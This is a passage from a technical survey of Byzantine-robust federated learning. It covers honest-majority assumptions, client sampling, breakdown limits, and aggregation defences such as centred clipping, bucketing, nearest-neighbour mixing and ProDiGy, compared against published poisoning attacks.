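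Other methods use a different condition. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) divides the workers into groups and assumes that, within each group, the right label is on average more likely than any wrong one. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) gives one relatively well-trained annotator as an example of a sufficient condition. But one such annotator isn't enough to identify the right labels if another is just as reliably wrong, since reversing the labels swaps their roles.

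These assumptions are reasonable for paid online work. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) cites several studies in which workers did no worse than random guessing. Guessers have a reliability of zero, so a few competent workers are enough to make the sum positive. An attacker in federated learning, however, has a reason to be consistently wrong.

### A majority of what?

The condition $f < n/2$ does not specify what to count. It might refer to registered clients, although one attacker may hold many registrations. In a single round, however, only the clients whose updates arrive can influence the result. If the server weights those updates, the honest clients need a majority of the weight.

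Suppose the server takes a weighted median, the value with half of the total weight on either side, and weights each client by the amount of data it reports. Seven honest clients have 1,000 examples each, and three attackers claim 3,000 each. The attackers are 30% of the clients but have 56% of the weight, so they control the median. Since the server can't check these reports, it would be safer to cap the weights or make them equal.

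Weighting by reputation can have the same effect. In Adaptive Federated Averaging, a client with 20 good verdicts has a reputation of 0.88 and a newcomer has 0.50. Four attackers who have behaved well for 20 rounds therefore outweigh six honest newcomers by 3.52 to 3.00. Reputation can also help honest clients. Four of them with 0.88 would outweigh six attackers whose reputations had fallen to 0.25, but only if the server's verdicts were right while those reputations formed.

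### Byzantine majorities by sampling

A server that draws a few clients at random each round will sometimes draw mostly Byzantine ones. Suppose 30% of a large population is Byzantine and the server draws ten clients. The number of Byzantine clients in the sample follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of six or more is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.3^k\,0.7^{10-k} \approx 0.047 .$$

Over 100 rounds, the chance of at least one such round is $1 - 0.953^{100}$, or about 99%. Even five Byzantine clients out of ten violate the assumption, and 15% of rounds have at least five.

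The binomial formula is slightly wrong for small populations, because the server doesn't draw the same client twice in a round. If six of 20 hospitals are Byzantine and the server draws ten, the chance that it draws all six is only 0.5%.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, work out how large the sample has to be. Let $\beta$ be the share of Byzantine clients in the population, $T$ the number of rounds and $p$ the probability with which every round should have an honest majority. A sample of

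$$\hat n = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\bigl(4T/(1-p)\bigr)}{D} \right\rceil + 2, \qquad D = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1}{4\beta(1-\beta)}$$

is enough, and if this exceeds the number of clients, the server has to include everyone. $D$ measures how far $\beta$ is from one half and shrinks to zero as $\beta$ approaches it. The table gives the result for 500 rounds and $p = 0.99$, next to the risk with only ten clients.

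| Byzantine share | Chance per round that at least five of ten are Byzantine | Sufficient sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 26 |
| 20% | 3.3% | 57 |
| 30% | 15% | 143 |
| 40% | 37% | 601 |

A 0.2% risk per round adds up to a 56% chance of at least one bad round over 500 rounds. The sufficient sample size doesn't depend on the population size, so 143 phones are enough whether there are ten thousand or ten million. It also grows slowly with the length of training. At a Byzantine share of 30%, ten times as many rounds require only 26 more clients per round.

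The formula is somewhat cautious. When Allouah and colleagues trained a model on handwritten characters with 150 clients, 30 of them Byzantine, training failed with samples of fewer than 30 clients, whereas the formula gives a minimum of 57. But they prove that, at least for large populations, the formula overestimates the necessary sample size by no more than a constant factor. They criticise an earlier analysis by Data and Diggavi for assuming that Byzantine clients make up less than a third of every sample, because random sampling can violate that assumption by chance.

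Sampling clients weakens the robustness guarantee even if every round has an honest majority, because the aggregation rule must be set to tolerate an unlucky draw. With 15 Byzantine clients among 150, Allouah and colleagues draw 26 clients per round and set the rule to tolerate 11 Byzantine ones, or 42% of the sample. By the formula from *Fixing by Mixing*, the trimmed mean's coefficient $\kappa$ rises from 0.84 when all 150 clients take part to 62 with this smaller sample. Larger samples help, but with a Byzantine share of 20%, sampling more than about 186 clients reduces the error by at most a constant factor.

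### Limiting the damage of a bad round

The server can try to limit the damage from rounds with a Byzantine majority instead of avoiding them. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023) does this by clipping. In most rounds, each client sends only the change in its gradient since the previous model, and the server clips these changes to a limit proportional to how far the model moved in the last step. The limit falls as training converges and the steps get shorter. Even if every client in the sample is Byzantine, they can change the server's gradient estimate only a little.

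Small errors could still add up, so in occasional, randomly chosen rounds, a larger group of clients sends complete gradients without clipping. This group needs an honest majority, and the method still assumes that fewer than half of all clients are Byzantine. Malinovsky and colleagues make the group large enough to have an honest majority whichever clients are in it. That takes 11 clients if five of 20 are Byzantine, and more than 200,000 if 100,000 of a million phones are.

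The method was tested with an attack that exploits sampling. The server drew four of 20 clients per round, and five of the 20 were Byzantine. The Byzantine clients pushed the model back towards its starting point whenever they had a majority in the sample, and otherwise behaved honestly. They have a majority in only about 3% of rounds, but without clipping the model stayed near its starting point. With clipping, it converged to the right solution.

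Reputation would be a poor defence against this attack. The attackers behave well in 97% of rounds, and in the other 3% their updates form the consensus, so a filter based on agreement would flag any honest client instead.

All clients had the same data in that test, which is the easiest case for the method. When clients' data differ, the proof allows for an error that training doesn't remove, and the bound on this error is inversely proportional to the probability of a large round. Allouah and colleagues point out that this probability has to be about one divided by the number of examples per client to keep the amount of computation comparable. With 1,000 examples per client, the bound would be about 1,000 times larger than if every round were large. The actual error may be much smaller. In tests on handwritten digits with differing data, a simplified version of the method, which has no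 proof, did at least as well as the same rules without clipping.

### One half and one third

The one-third limit on Byzantine participants, often given in work on distributed computing, applies to a different problem called Byzantine agreement. In that problem, computers have to agree on a common value by exchanging messages without a trusted server.

Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease explained the problem with a story about generals. A commander sends orders to two lieutenants, and one of the three may be a traitor. The first lieutenant receives an order to attack, but the second says he received an order to retreat. The first can't tell whether the commander sent conflicting orders or the second lieutenant is lying. Three participants therefore can't guarantee agreement among the loyal ones if one is a traitor. In general, $n$ participants can guarantee it with $f$ traitors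 only if $n > 3f$.

If the commander signs the orders, the second lieutenant can prove what the order was, and the limit of one third disappears. In federated learning, a trusted server also removes this limit. Each client sends one update to the server, and all clients receive the same model, so a Byzantine client can't tell different clients different things. With ten clients, the server can therefore tolerate four Byzantine ones, whereas without a server or signatures the clients could tolerate only three. Liu and colleagues note that clients can do without the server if $f < n/3$, by using a broadcast protocol that ensures everyone receives the same message.

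Neither signatures nor a trusted server changes the limit of one half. A signature shows who sent a vector, but not whether the vector is right. All ten clients in the two-worlds example could sign their messages, and the server would still have no basis for choosing between $a$ and $b$.

### Checking the assumption from inside

The server can't confirm from the updates alone that most clients are honest. If six clients send $a$ and four send $b$, the six may be honest or they may be attackers. The Bayesian method's estimate of the number of bad clients doesn't help, because it also assumes that most clients are honest. The server also can't tell whether there are exactly $f$ Byzantine clients or fewer, since a Byzantine client may behave perfectly.

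The server can sometimes detect that one of its assumptions is false. Suppose it expects honest updates to lie within a distance of 1 of each other, and ten clients send four updates near 0, three near 10 and three near 20. An honest majority would include at least six clients, but no six updates are that close together. Either there is no honest majority or honest clients differ more than the server expected. But attackers with a majority can avoid detection by sending updates that are close to each other.

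Evidence for the assumption therefore has to come from outside the updates, such as knowledge of who runs the clients and how they might fail. If each of twelve hospitals has a 10% chance of being faulty, independently of the others, the chance that six or more are faulty is about 1 in 1,800. But if seven of them use the same scanner software, a single bug can make a majority faulty at once, and their updates may agree closely.

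## Harm a dishonest minority can do while looking normal

When most clients are honest, a good aggregation rule can keep its output near their updates. The model may still fail to learn, because an output near the honest mean can point in the wrong direction.

### Near the honest mean but pointing the wrong way

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) gives an example in which three honest clients send the gradients −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two Byzantine clients send −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1, but the median of all five is −0.1. A server that uses the median therefore moves the parameter in the wrong direction, even though most clients are honest.

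The median's error stays within its guaranteed bound here. By the formula in *Fixing by Mixing*, the median's coefficient $\kappa$ for five clients with $f=2$ is 36. The honest variance is about 0.027, so the guarantee allows an error of up to 0.98, and the actual error is 0.2. But the honest mean is smaller than that, so the error is enough to reverse its sign. Xie and colleagues propose a stricter test, which requires that, on average, the output points no more than 90 degrees away from the true gradient.

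The attackers succeed by filling the low end of the sorted list, which makes the lowest honest value the median. With 13 honest clients out of 25 and normally distributed noise, the lowest honest value is on average 1.67 standard deviations below the mean. The median then has the wrong sign on average wherever the true gradient is smaller than that. This becomes more likely as training continues, because gradients shrink near a good model while the noise from small batches remains.

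Krum can fail in the same way. Suppose six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three Byzantine clients all send −0.1. Krum picks the update with the lowest score. Each −0.1 scores 0.0244 and the best honest update scores 0.0304, so Krum outputs −0.1. In tests on CIFAR-10 images with 25 clients, the median failed against 12 Byzantine clients and Krum failed against 11. These are the largest numbers of Byzantine clients for which each rule has a guarantee.

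Training can go wrong even without attackers. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a model on handwritten digits with 16 honest clients. Each digit was half as common as the one before, and each client computed its gradient from a single image, so most gradients came from the two most common digits. With the median, the geometric median or Krum, the model learned only those two digits, which limited its accuracy to 75%, but the trimmed mean did not have this limit.

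### Room inside the honest spread

A server that judges updates by closeness has to accept honest updates at the edge of the normal spread, so it also has to accept a Byzantine update in the same place. If a tenth of the clients shift their updates by one standard deviation in the same direction, the average moves by a tenth of a standard deviation. The lower bound on $\kappa$ shows that no rule can prevent such errors entirely. Adding clients doesn't help if the Byzantine share $\delta$ stays the same.

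A malicious update is easier to hide when the model has many parameters. Suppose each of the $d$ coordinates of an honest update has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. A typical honest update is then about $\sigma\sqrt d$ away from the honest mean. A malicious update that is off by half a standard deviation in every coordinate is half as far away, so it looks more typical than the honest ones. Its squared distance to an honest update is about $1.25\,d\sigma^2$, while the squared distance between two honest updates is about $2\,d\sigma^2$. Krum would therefore select it over a typical honest update.

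The Byzantine clients' errors are smaller than the honest clients' errors but do more damage, because they all point the same way, while the honest clients' errors point in different directions and mostly cancel in the average.

### How small biases add up

Honest clients' random errors partly cancel from one round to the next, so errors of size $\sigma$ add up to about $\sigma\sqrt T$ after $T$ rounds. A constant bias $b$ from dishonest clients adds up to $bT$. If $b = 0.1\sigma$, the two totals are equal after 100 rounds, and after 10,000 rounds the bias has contributed ten times as much as the random errors.

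The model doesn't usually drift away forever, because the true gradient pushes back. Take a model with one parameter $w$ and the loss $\mu w^2/2$, where $\mu$ measures how steeply the loss curves. The gradient is $\mu w$, so it cancels the bias when the parameter is $b/\mu$ away from the best value. The loss there is

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\left(\frac{b}{\mu}\right)^2 = \frac{b^2}{2\mu}$$

above its minimum. A small bias can therefore do a lot of harm where the loss is nearly flat.

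Karimireddy and colleagues prove that such an error is unavoidable for any method that would give the same result if the clients' names were shuffled every round. Such methods include the medians, the trimmed mean and Krum. For some training problems, the remaining loss is at least proportional to $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$, where $\sigma^2$ is now the variance of a whole honest gradient. The theorem proves that the error never goes away, although they describe this as eventual divergence.

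### The early attack studies

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) demonstrated this harm with ALIE, the attack that later worked against FLARE. The attackers could estimate the spread of honest clients' updates from their own data alone, because all clients drew their data from the same source. In the CIFAR-10 test, about 20% of the 51 clients shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. The model reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack.

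| Rule | Reported drop | Accuracy this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% | about 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |

The drops must be relative, since accuracy can't fall by 66 points from 59.6%. Bulyan selects updates with Krum and then combines them with a kind of trimmed mean. Plain averaging did best because it diluted the shift with all the honest updates. Krum could select a shifted update outright, and its accuracy fell by a third even when only 5% of the clients were corrupt.

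A smaller shift could add a backdoor without much loss of accuracy. When 12 of the 51 clients were corrupt and the server used the trimmed mean, the model misclassified all digit images that contained a certain pattern. Its accuracy on normal digits was 95.3%, compared with 96.1% without an attack, so checking only the overall accuracy would probably not have revealed the backdoor.

Later, Fang and colleagues (2020) tailored malicious updates to the aggregation rule the server used as its defence, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) also adapted them to the data. Both studies assumed that the attacker might control a fifth or more of the clients.

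These measurements are now mostly of historical interest, because the networks were small and the defences treated each round separately. The weakness the results exposed led to defences that also use information from earlier rounds.

### Momentum and centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed that each client send a running average of its gradients, called momentum, instead of the latest gradient:

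$$m_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,g_i + \beta\, m_i .$$

Here $g_i$ is client $i$'s new gradient and $\beta$ sets how long past gradients affect the average. With $\beta = 0.9$, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the honest noise to about 23% of its original value, as long as the model changes slowly. A constant bias does not shrink, so a bias of half the original standard deviation, which was well inside the honest spread, is now about 2.2 standard deviations from the honest mean. With $\beta = 0.99$, it is seven standard deviations away.

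A Byzantine client can ignore the formula and send anything, but to look normal it must now stay within a much narrower spread.

They combined momentum with a new rule called centred clipping. The server starts from the previous round's output $v$ and limits how far each client can pull it:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n (x_i - v)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v\rVert}\right).$$

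No client can move the output by more than $\tau/n$. If the previous output was 0.1, the five gradients from the first example give a new output of 0.02 with $\tau = 0.2$, which is too small but has the right sign. With $\tau = 0.3$ they give −0.02, which has the wrong sign. $\tau$ has to match the spread among honest clients. Momentum shrinks that spread, so the server can use a smaller $\tau$.

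With momentum and a suitable rule, the error can shrink towards zero as training continues, which is impossible for rules without memory. The proof for centred clipping covers only up to 10% Byzantine clients and contains a constant of 4,000, so the bound is of little use for predicting accuracy in practice. In experiments with 25 clients on CIFAR-10, momentum generally helped every rule, and centred clipping was the best in almost every test. With five Byzantine clients using the ALIE attack, it performed almost as well as training without attackers.

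The theory requires the same clients to be Byzantine throughout. If the set of Byzantine clients can change every round, the permanent error applies to every method, with or without memory. Momentum also needs clients that return often enough to build an average, so, like reputation, it suits hospitals better than phones.

### How many attackers are realistic?

Attacks that need many malicious clients may be too expensive to carry out on phones. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that most studies assume far too many attackers. They found that earlier work on attacks meant to lower overall accuracy typically used 50 to 100 clients and made 20% to 50% of them malicious. Gboard has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them would take 250 million phones. At their estimate of $25 per phone, buying that many would cost over $6 billion.

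They consider 0.1% a realistic upper limit on the share of clients with poisoned data, and 0.01% on the share that send vectors of the attacker's choosing, which requires breaking into the device. For Gboard, 0.01% is still 100,000 phones. The table gives the accuracies they report for plain averaging.

| Data | No attack | 0.1% with poisoned data | 0.01% with chosen vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
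| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchases | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

(These figures come from the paper's introduction. Its results section gives a loss of only about two points for chosen vectors on handwritten characters.)

Robust rules lost at most about one point of accuracy at these shares. Plain clipping did about as well as Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, with much less computation. Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested slow poisoning over 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of the clients sending vectors chosen by the attacker. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, while clipping lost less than 5%.

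Sampling explains much of this. If the server picks 50 clients per round and 0.1% of the population is malicious, only about 5% of rounds include an attacker. The true gradient can correct the model in the other rounds.

The case for plain averaging is weaker than the table suggests, because Shejwalkar and colleagues measure an attack by the model's highest accuracy in any round. When attackers make up 0.01% of clients, the first one appears after about 200 rounds on average and can then ruin the model with a single huge vector. The model's score would still reflect its accuracy before the attack. A server would benefit from that earlier accuracy only if it noticed the damage and restored the old model.

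The argument also depends on who the clients are. One bad hospital among twelve is already 8% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that contracts and professionally maintained software make such an attack unlikely at hospitals and banks. They also assume the operator can keep out Sybils (fake clients). But their estimates are based on the cost of taking over devices, so they don't apply to the number of clients a software bug can affect.

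Even a small loss of accuracy may matter. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company with no reliable benchmark for its task may never learn that its model, which reaches 80% accuracy, could have reached 85%.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 attacks and 17 defences under the same conditions. The table shows accuracy averaged over the defences when clients sent one gradient per round. "Similar" and "different" refer to the clients' data.

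| Attack | Digits, similar | Digits, different | Photographs, similar | Photographs, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 93.7 | 74.7 | 63.0 |
| Random noise | 58.0 | 66.2 | 52.1 | 42.8 |
| ALIE | 88.7 | 31.6 | 74.4 | 57.7 |
| Fang and colleagues' attack | 67.6 | 45.9 | 53.3 | 29.1 |
| MinMax (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr) | 87.2 | 27.6 | 67.1 | 49.9 |

ALIE hardly reduced accuracy on the photographs when clients had similar data, whereas it had caused large drops in 2019. Zhang and colleagues think the attack's standard formula gave too small a shift. Random noise, which isn't designed to blend in, often did more damage on average, partly because some defences handle crude attacks badly. The hidden attacks became much more effective on the digits when the clients' data differed.

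Centred clipping did only slightly better than plain averaging in this benchmark. Across all eight attacks on the updates themselves, its mean accuracy was 66.8% on digits and 61.9% on photographs, compared with 62.4% and 57.2% for plain averaging and 72.5% and 68.8% for the ordinary median. Many of these attacks are crude, so the means don't show how well centred clipping handles the slow attacks it was designed for.

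The best defence without trusted data was DnC, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed in 2021. It reached 83.3% and 69.8%. DnC finds the direction in which the updates vary most and discards the updates furthest out along it. Attackers who all shift their updates the same way can stand out in that direction even if each coordinate looks normal. That direction is harder to find when the server has few clients and the updates are very noisy.

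The benchmark doesn't settle the dispute about how many attackers are realistic. Every client took part in every round, so sampling couldn't keep attackers out. Later tests have also used high shares of attackers, up to 30% in both FLARE and Bouchiha and Blanc's 2026 study. Such tests are relevant to small groups of organisations, but they provide little evidence about a service with a billion phones.

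### A good record for a biased client

A reputation system can make a hidden attack worse by giving the attacker's updates more weight. If a client biases its updates but keeps them within the range of honest ones, the filter accepts them every time. In Adaptive Federated Averaging, 100 accepted updates give the client a reputation of 0.97, almost twice that of a newcomer.

A dishonest client may earn a better score than honest clients. Suppose three of ten clients are attackers, and their updates are half as far from the consensus as the honest clients' updates. The version of FedTruth that weights clients by the inverse of their distance then gives the attackers 46% of the weight. As this weight pulls the consensus towards their updates, their scores improve further.

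Younesi and colleagues built an attack called Statistical Mimicry on this principle to test FLARE. The malicious client mixes its honest gradient with a synthetic one and adds the same small drift every round. They designed the drift to be undetectable in any single round.

Momentum and reputation both use past rounds. Momentum averages a client's updates, which reduces the noise and leaves the bias visible. Reputation usually averages the verdicts on those updates, so a client judged normal in every round still looks normal after a hundred rounds. To catch a small, steady bias, a server therefore has to compare what clients have sent over many rounds. But averaging over rounds makes an honest client with unusual data stand out just as clearly.

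## Honest clients whose data differ from the rest

Suppose twelve hospitals jointly train a model that predicts complications from blood tests, and one of them treats nearly all the region's patients with sickle cell disease. Haemoglobin levels that signal danger in most people are normal for these patients, so the hospital's update is far from the other eleven. Without that update, the model won't work for these patients. But an attacker who wanted the model to ignore low haemoglobin could send the same update.

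An update a million times longer than the rest probably doesn't come from normal training, and one that points in a new random direction every round looks more like noise than the effect of unusual patients. But the hospital's update has an ordinary length and points in roughly the same direction every round, and a careful attacker's would too. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) concludes that the server can't distinguish a malicious client from an honest one with very unusual data. The server would need information from outside the update, which a phone call to the hospital might provide.

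### How far honest clients may differ

The guarantee for training with an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule assumes a fixed bound $G^2$ on the variance of the honest clients' gradients. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues show that even very simple problems violate this assumption. For example, two honest clients might fit the line $y = \theta x$ by least squares, one with the single data point $x=1$, $y=0$ and the other with $x=0$, $y=1$. Their gradients are $\theta$ and 0, so the variance is $\theta^2/4$, which exceeds any fixed bound once $\theta$ is large enough.

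They therefore use a looser condition, called $(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of honest client $i$'s loss and $\bar g$ the average over the $n-f$ honest clients. At every setting of the model's parameters, the gradients must satisfy

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\lVert g_i - \bar g\rVert^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\lVert \bar g\rVert^2 .$$

The condition limits the variance of the honest gradients to a fixed amount plus a multiple of the squared length of their average. $G$ covers the disagreement that remains at the best model for the honest clients as a group, where the average gradient is zero. $B$ covers disagreement that grows as the average gradient gets longer. The two clients above satisfy the condition with $G=0$ and $B=1$, because their average gradient is $\theta/2$ and its square equals the variance.

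A single unusual client can make $B$ large. Suppose eleven of the twelve hospitals are honest. Ten of them have a gradient of zero because the model already suits their patients, and the sickle cell hospital has gradient $g$. The average is $g/11$ and the variance is $10\lVert g\rVert^2/121$, ten times the squared length of the average. If $g$ can have any length, the condition holds only if $B^2$ is at least 10.

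### A breakdown point below one half

Allouah and colleagues prove that an algorithm can guarantee a bounded error only if

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

For $B=0$ this is the usual limit of one half, which follows from the symmetry between two equal groups. The limit falls to one third for $B=1$ and one sixth for $B=2$. With $B^2=10$ it is one twelfth, so even one attacker among the twelve hospitals is too many. The limit falls because a server that uses updates from a hospital with unusual patients must also use updates from an attacker who claims to have such patients.

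Some error is unavoidable even below the limit. In the worst case, the honest clients' average loss ends up above its minimum by at least

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f\,G^2}{n-(2+B^2)f}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a lower bound on the curvature of that average loss, so at a distance $r$ from its minimum, the loss is at least $\mu r^2/2$ above its minimum value. With $n=20$ and $B=G=\mu=1$, the unavoidable error is 0.0625 for four Byzantine clients and 0.375 for six. With seven, the Byzantine share exceeds one third and the error has no upper limit.

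The proof compares two scenarios that look the same to the server. A small version needs only three clients, one of them Byzantine, and a model with one parameter $\theta$. The clients behave as if they had these losses:

- Client 1 has $(\theta-z)^2/2$, which is lowest at $z$.
- Client 2 has $\theta^2/(2K)$, where $K$ is large, so its loss is almost flat.
- Client 3 has $\theta^2/2$, which is lowest at 0.

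If client 3 is Byzantine, the best parameter for the other two is close to $z$, because client 2's loss hardly changes between 0 and $z$. If client 1 is Byzantine, the best parameter for the other two is 0. Any parameter the server chooses is about $z/2$ or more away from the best one in at least one of these scenarios.

For two honest clients and $B=1$, the dissimilarity condition simplifies to $-g_1g_2 \le G^2$, which allows any $z$ up to $2G\sqrt K$. With $G=1$ and $K=100$, $z$ can be 20, and the loss is then about 25 too high in one of the scenarios. With $K=10{,}000$, $z$ can be 200 and the loss about 2,500 too high. Since $K$ has no upper limit, the server can't guarantee any bound on this excess loss, even though two of the three clients are honest. Client 2 counts towards the honest majority but barely helps the server tell whether the answer is 0 or $z$.

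The full proof assigns these losses to groups of $f$, $n-2f$ and $f$ clients. When $f/n$ is below the threshold, the condition limits $K$, and choosing a suitably large permitted value of $K$ gives the formula for $\varepsilon$.

Existing aggregation rules have guarantees only well below this threshold. Allouah and colleagues prove that gradient descent works with a rule whose robustness coefficient $\kappa$ satisfies $\kappa B^2<1$. For ten clients and $f=2$, the trimmed mean's coefficient of 2.7 requires $B$ to be below about 0.6, whereas the theorem rules out only values of $\sqrt3 \approx 1.7$ and above. In their bound, training also slows down as $\kappa B^2$ approaches 1, and they don't know whether this slowdown is unavoidable.

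In an experiment to find where training fails in practice, each of ten honest clients had images of only one digit, and between one and nine added Byzantine clients reversed their gradients. The clients trained a logistic regression model with the trimmed mean, Krum and both medians as aggregation rules. All four rules failed once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine. The theorem gives a breakdown point of one quarter when $B^2=2$, so it could explain the failure, but the experiment doesn't rule out that a better algorithm would have worked.

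A model large enough to fit every honest client's data at once may avoid the permanent error, because all the honest clients' gradients are then zero at the same parameters and $G=0$. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the optimum despite attackers if $B^2$ is below $1/(60c\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the Byzantine share and $c$ is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. With $c=1$ and a tenth of the clients Byzantine, $B$ must be below about 0.4. The sickle cell hospital would violate this condition even if the model could fit its patients' data.

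### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues repeated the test with rare digits and no attackers, this time splitting the images by class among 20 clients. The median reached only 80% accuracy, compared with 99% for plain averaging, because the model again learned only the most common digits. Larger batches don't fix this because they make each client's gradient more accurate without making the clients' gradients more alike.

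An attacker can exploit the same weakness with the *mimic* attack, in which all Byzantine clients copy the same honest client's update every round. No filter can detect a false update, because an honest client computed every vector, but the chosen client's update now counts several times.

Bucketing tries to make the updates more alike before the server applies a robust rule:

1. The server puts the updates in random order.
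2. It divides them into groups of $s$, called buckets.
3. It averages the updates in each bucket.
4. It applies the median, Krum or another rule to these averages.

Averaging updates in buckets of $s$ divides the honest variance by $s$, but one Byzantine update can corrupt a whole bucket. With 20 clients, four of them Byzantine, and buckets of two, up to four of the ten buckets are corrupted, so the Byzantine share can rise from 20% to 40%. With buckets of three, up to four of the seven can be corrupted, which would leave honest buckets in the minority.

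The table shows accuracy on digits when clients' data differed. The mimic test used 25 clients, five of them Byzantine, and each bucket held two updates.

| Rule | No attacker | No attacker, with bucketing | Mimic | Mimic, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
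| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Bucketing helped the medians and Krum a lot, but none of them beat plain averaging in these two tests. Centred clipping needed little help, probably because it shortens distant updates instead of discarding them. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend it for practical use, together with momentum.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

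Bucketing groups updates at random, so the grouping can be poor in any given round. *Fixing by Mixing* replaces random grouping with a deterministic procedure, nearest-neighbour mixing. The server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule to the $n$ mixed updates. Finding the neighbours takes about as much computation as Krum.

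Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing changes a rule's coefficient from $\kappa$ to at most

$$\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

For 100 clients and $f=1$, this lowers Krum's bound from 6.1 to 0.57. For $f=10$, the new bound is 6.9, slightly worse than the 6.75 for Krum alone, so the theorem gives a better bound only when fewer than about a tenth of the clients are Byzantine.

The measured improvement was larger than this suggests. They trained on handwritten digits with 17 clients whose data differed greatly, four of them Byzantine, and tried five attacks. The table gives the accuracy under whichever attack did the most damage. Each figure is the highest accuracy reached during training, so the final models may have been less accurate.

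| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Both methods work by reducing the spread among many differing clients, which does little to help the sickle cell hospital. Suppose all twelve hospitals are honest, eleven send 0 and the sickle cell hospital sends 12, so the honest average is 1. Buckets of two give one average of 6 and five of 0, and their median is 0. Mixing with $f=1$ turns the hospital's 12 into about 1.09 and leaves the others at 0, so the median is again 0 and the hospital has no influence under either method.

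### ProDiGy and suspicious similarity

Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *PRODIGY*, start from the observation that honest clients with different data shouldn't send nearly identical updates. If several updates agree too well, their senders may be colluding. Their method, ProDiGy, multiplies two scores for each client:

- The proximity score is 1 divided by the sum of squared distances to other clients' updates. The server leaves out the $f-1$ nearest clients, which may be accomplices, and the $f$ furthest, which may be attackers.
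- The dissimilarity score looks at the client and its $f-1$ nearest neighbours. It is the standard deviation of their updates divided by the length of their mean.

The server excludes the $f$ clients with the lowest products and averages the rest, weighted by their products. If $f$ attackers all send the same vector, the standard deviation in their group is zero, so their scores are zero and the server excludes them.

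Ergisi and colleagues tested ProDiGy on CIFAR-10 photographs with ten clients, three of them Byzantine. The data differed strongly between clients, and each client trained for ten steps per round. The table gives the final accuracy.

| Method | No attack | ALIE | Flipped labels | Reversed updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 75.3 | 14.5 | 58.8 | 10.0 |
| Mixing and trimmed mean | 77.0 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 69.3 |
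| Mixing and centred clipping | 76.6 | 23.7 | 61.8 | 65.9 |
| ProDiGy | 74.7 | 66.1 | 62.7 | 61.5 |

ProDiGy was the only method that withstood ALIE, in which colluding clients place their updates within the honest spread. But in this version of ALIE all attackers sent the same vector, which is what the dissimilarity score detects. Attackers who reversed their own updates sent different vectors, and ProDiGy did worse against them than the other two robust methods. When clients used momentum, plain averaging withstood reversed updates best, with 64.0% compared with ProDiGy's 46.7%. Colluding attackers could presumably spread out their vectors on purpose. Ergisi and colleagues leave such attacks to future work and do not yet have a theoretical guarantee.

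An honest client with unusual data still scores badly, because its update is far from almost all the others. If $f$ attackers send identical vectors, they take the $f$ lowest places in the ranking, and the sickle cell hospital keeps a small weight. In a round without attackers, the server still drops $f$ clients, probably including the hospital.

### Learning the weights

Parsa and colleagues worry that removing attackers leaves the remaining clients with an unbalanced mix of data, which equal weights don't correct. Their method, FedLAW, learns the weights during training. Each step takes two exchanges with the clients:

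1. The server sends out the model, and each client $i$ returns its gradient $g_i$.
2. The server makes a provisional update with the current weights and sends out the result.
3. Each client returns its loss $\ell_i$ and a new gradient at the provisional model.
4. The server computes the weighted average $\tilde g$ of the new gradients and changes each weight to $w_i + \alpha\beta\, g_i\cdot\tilde g - \beta\ell_i$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes.
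5. It keeps the $s$ largest weights, sets the others to zero and adjusts the rest so that they add up to one and none exceeds a cap.
6. It updates the original model with the first gradients and the new weights.

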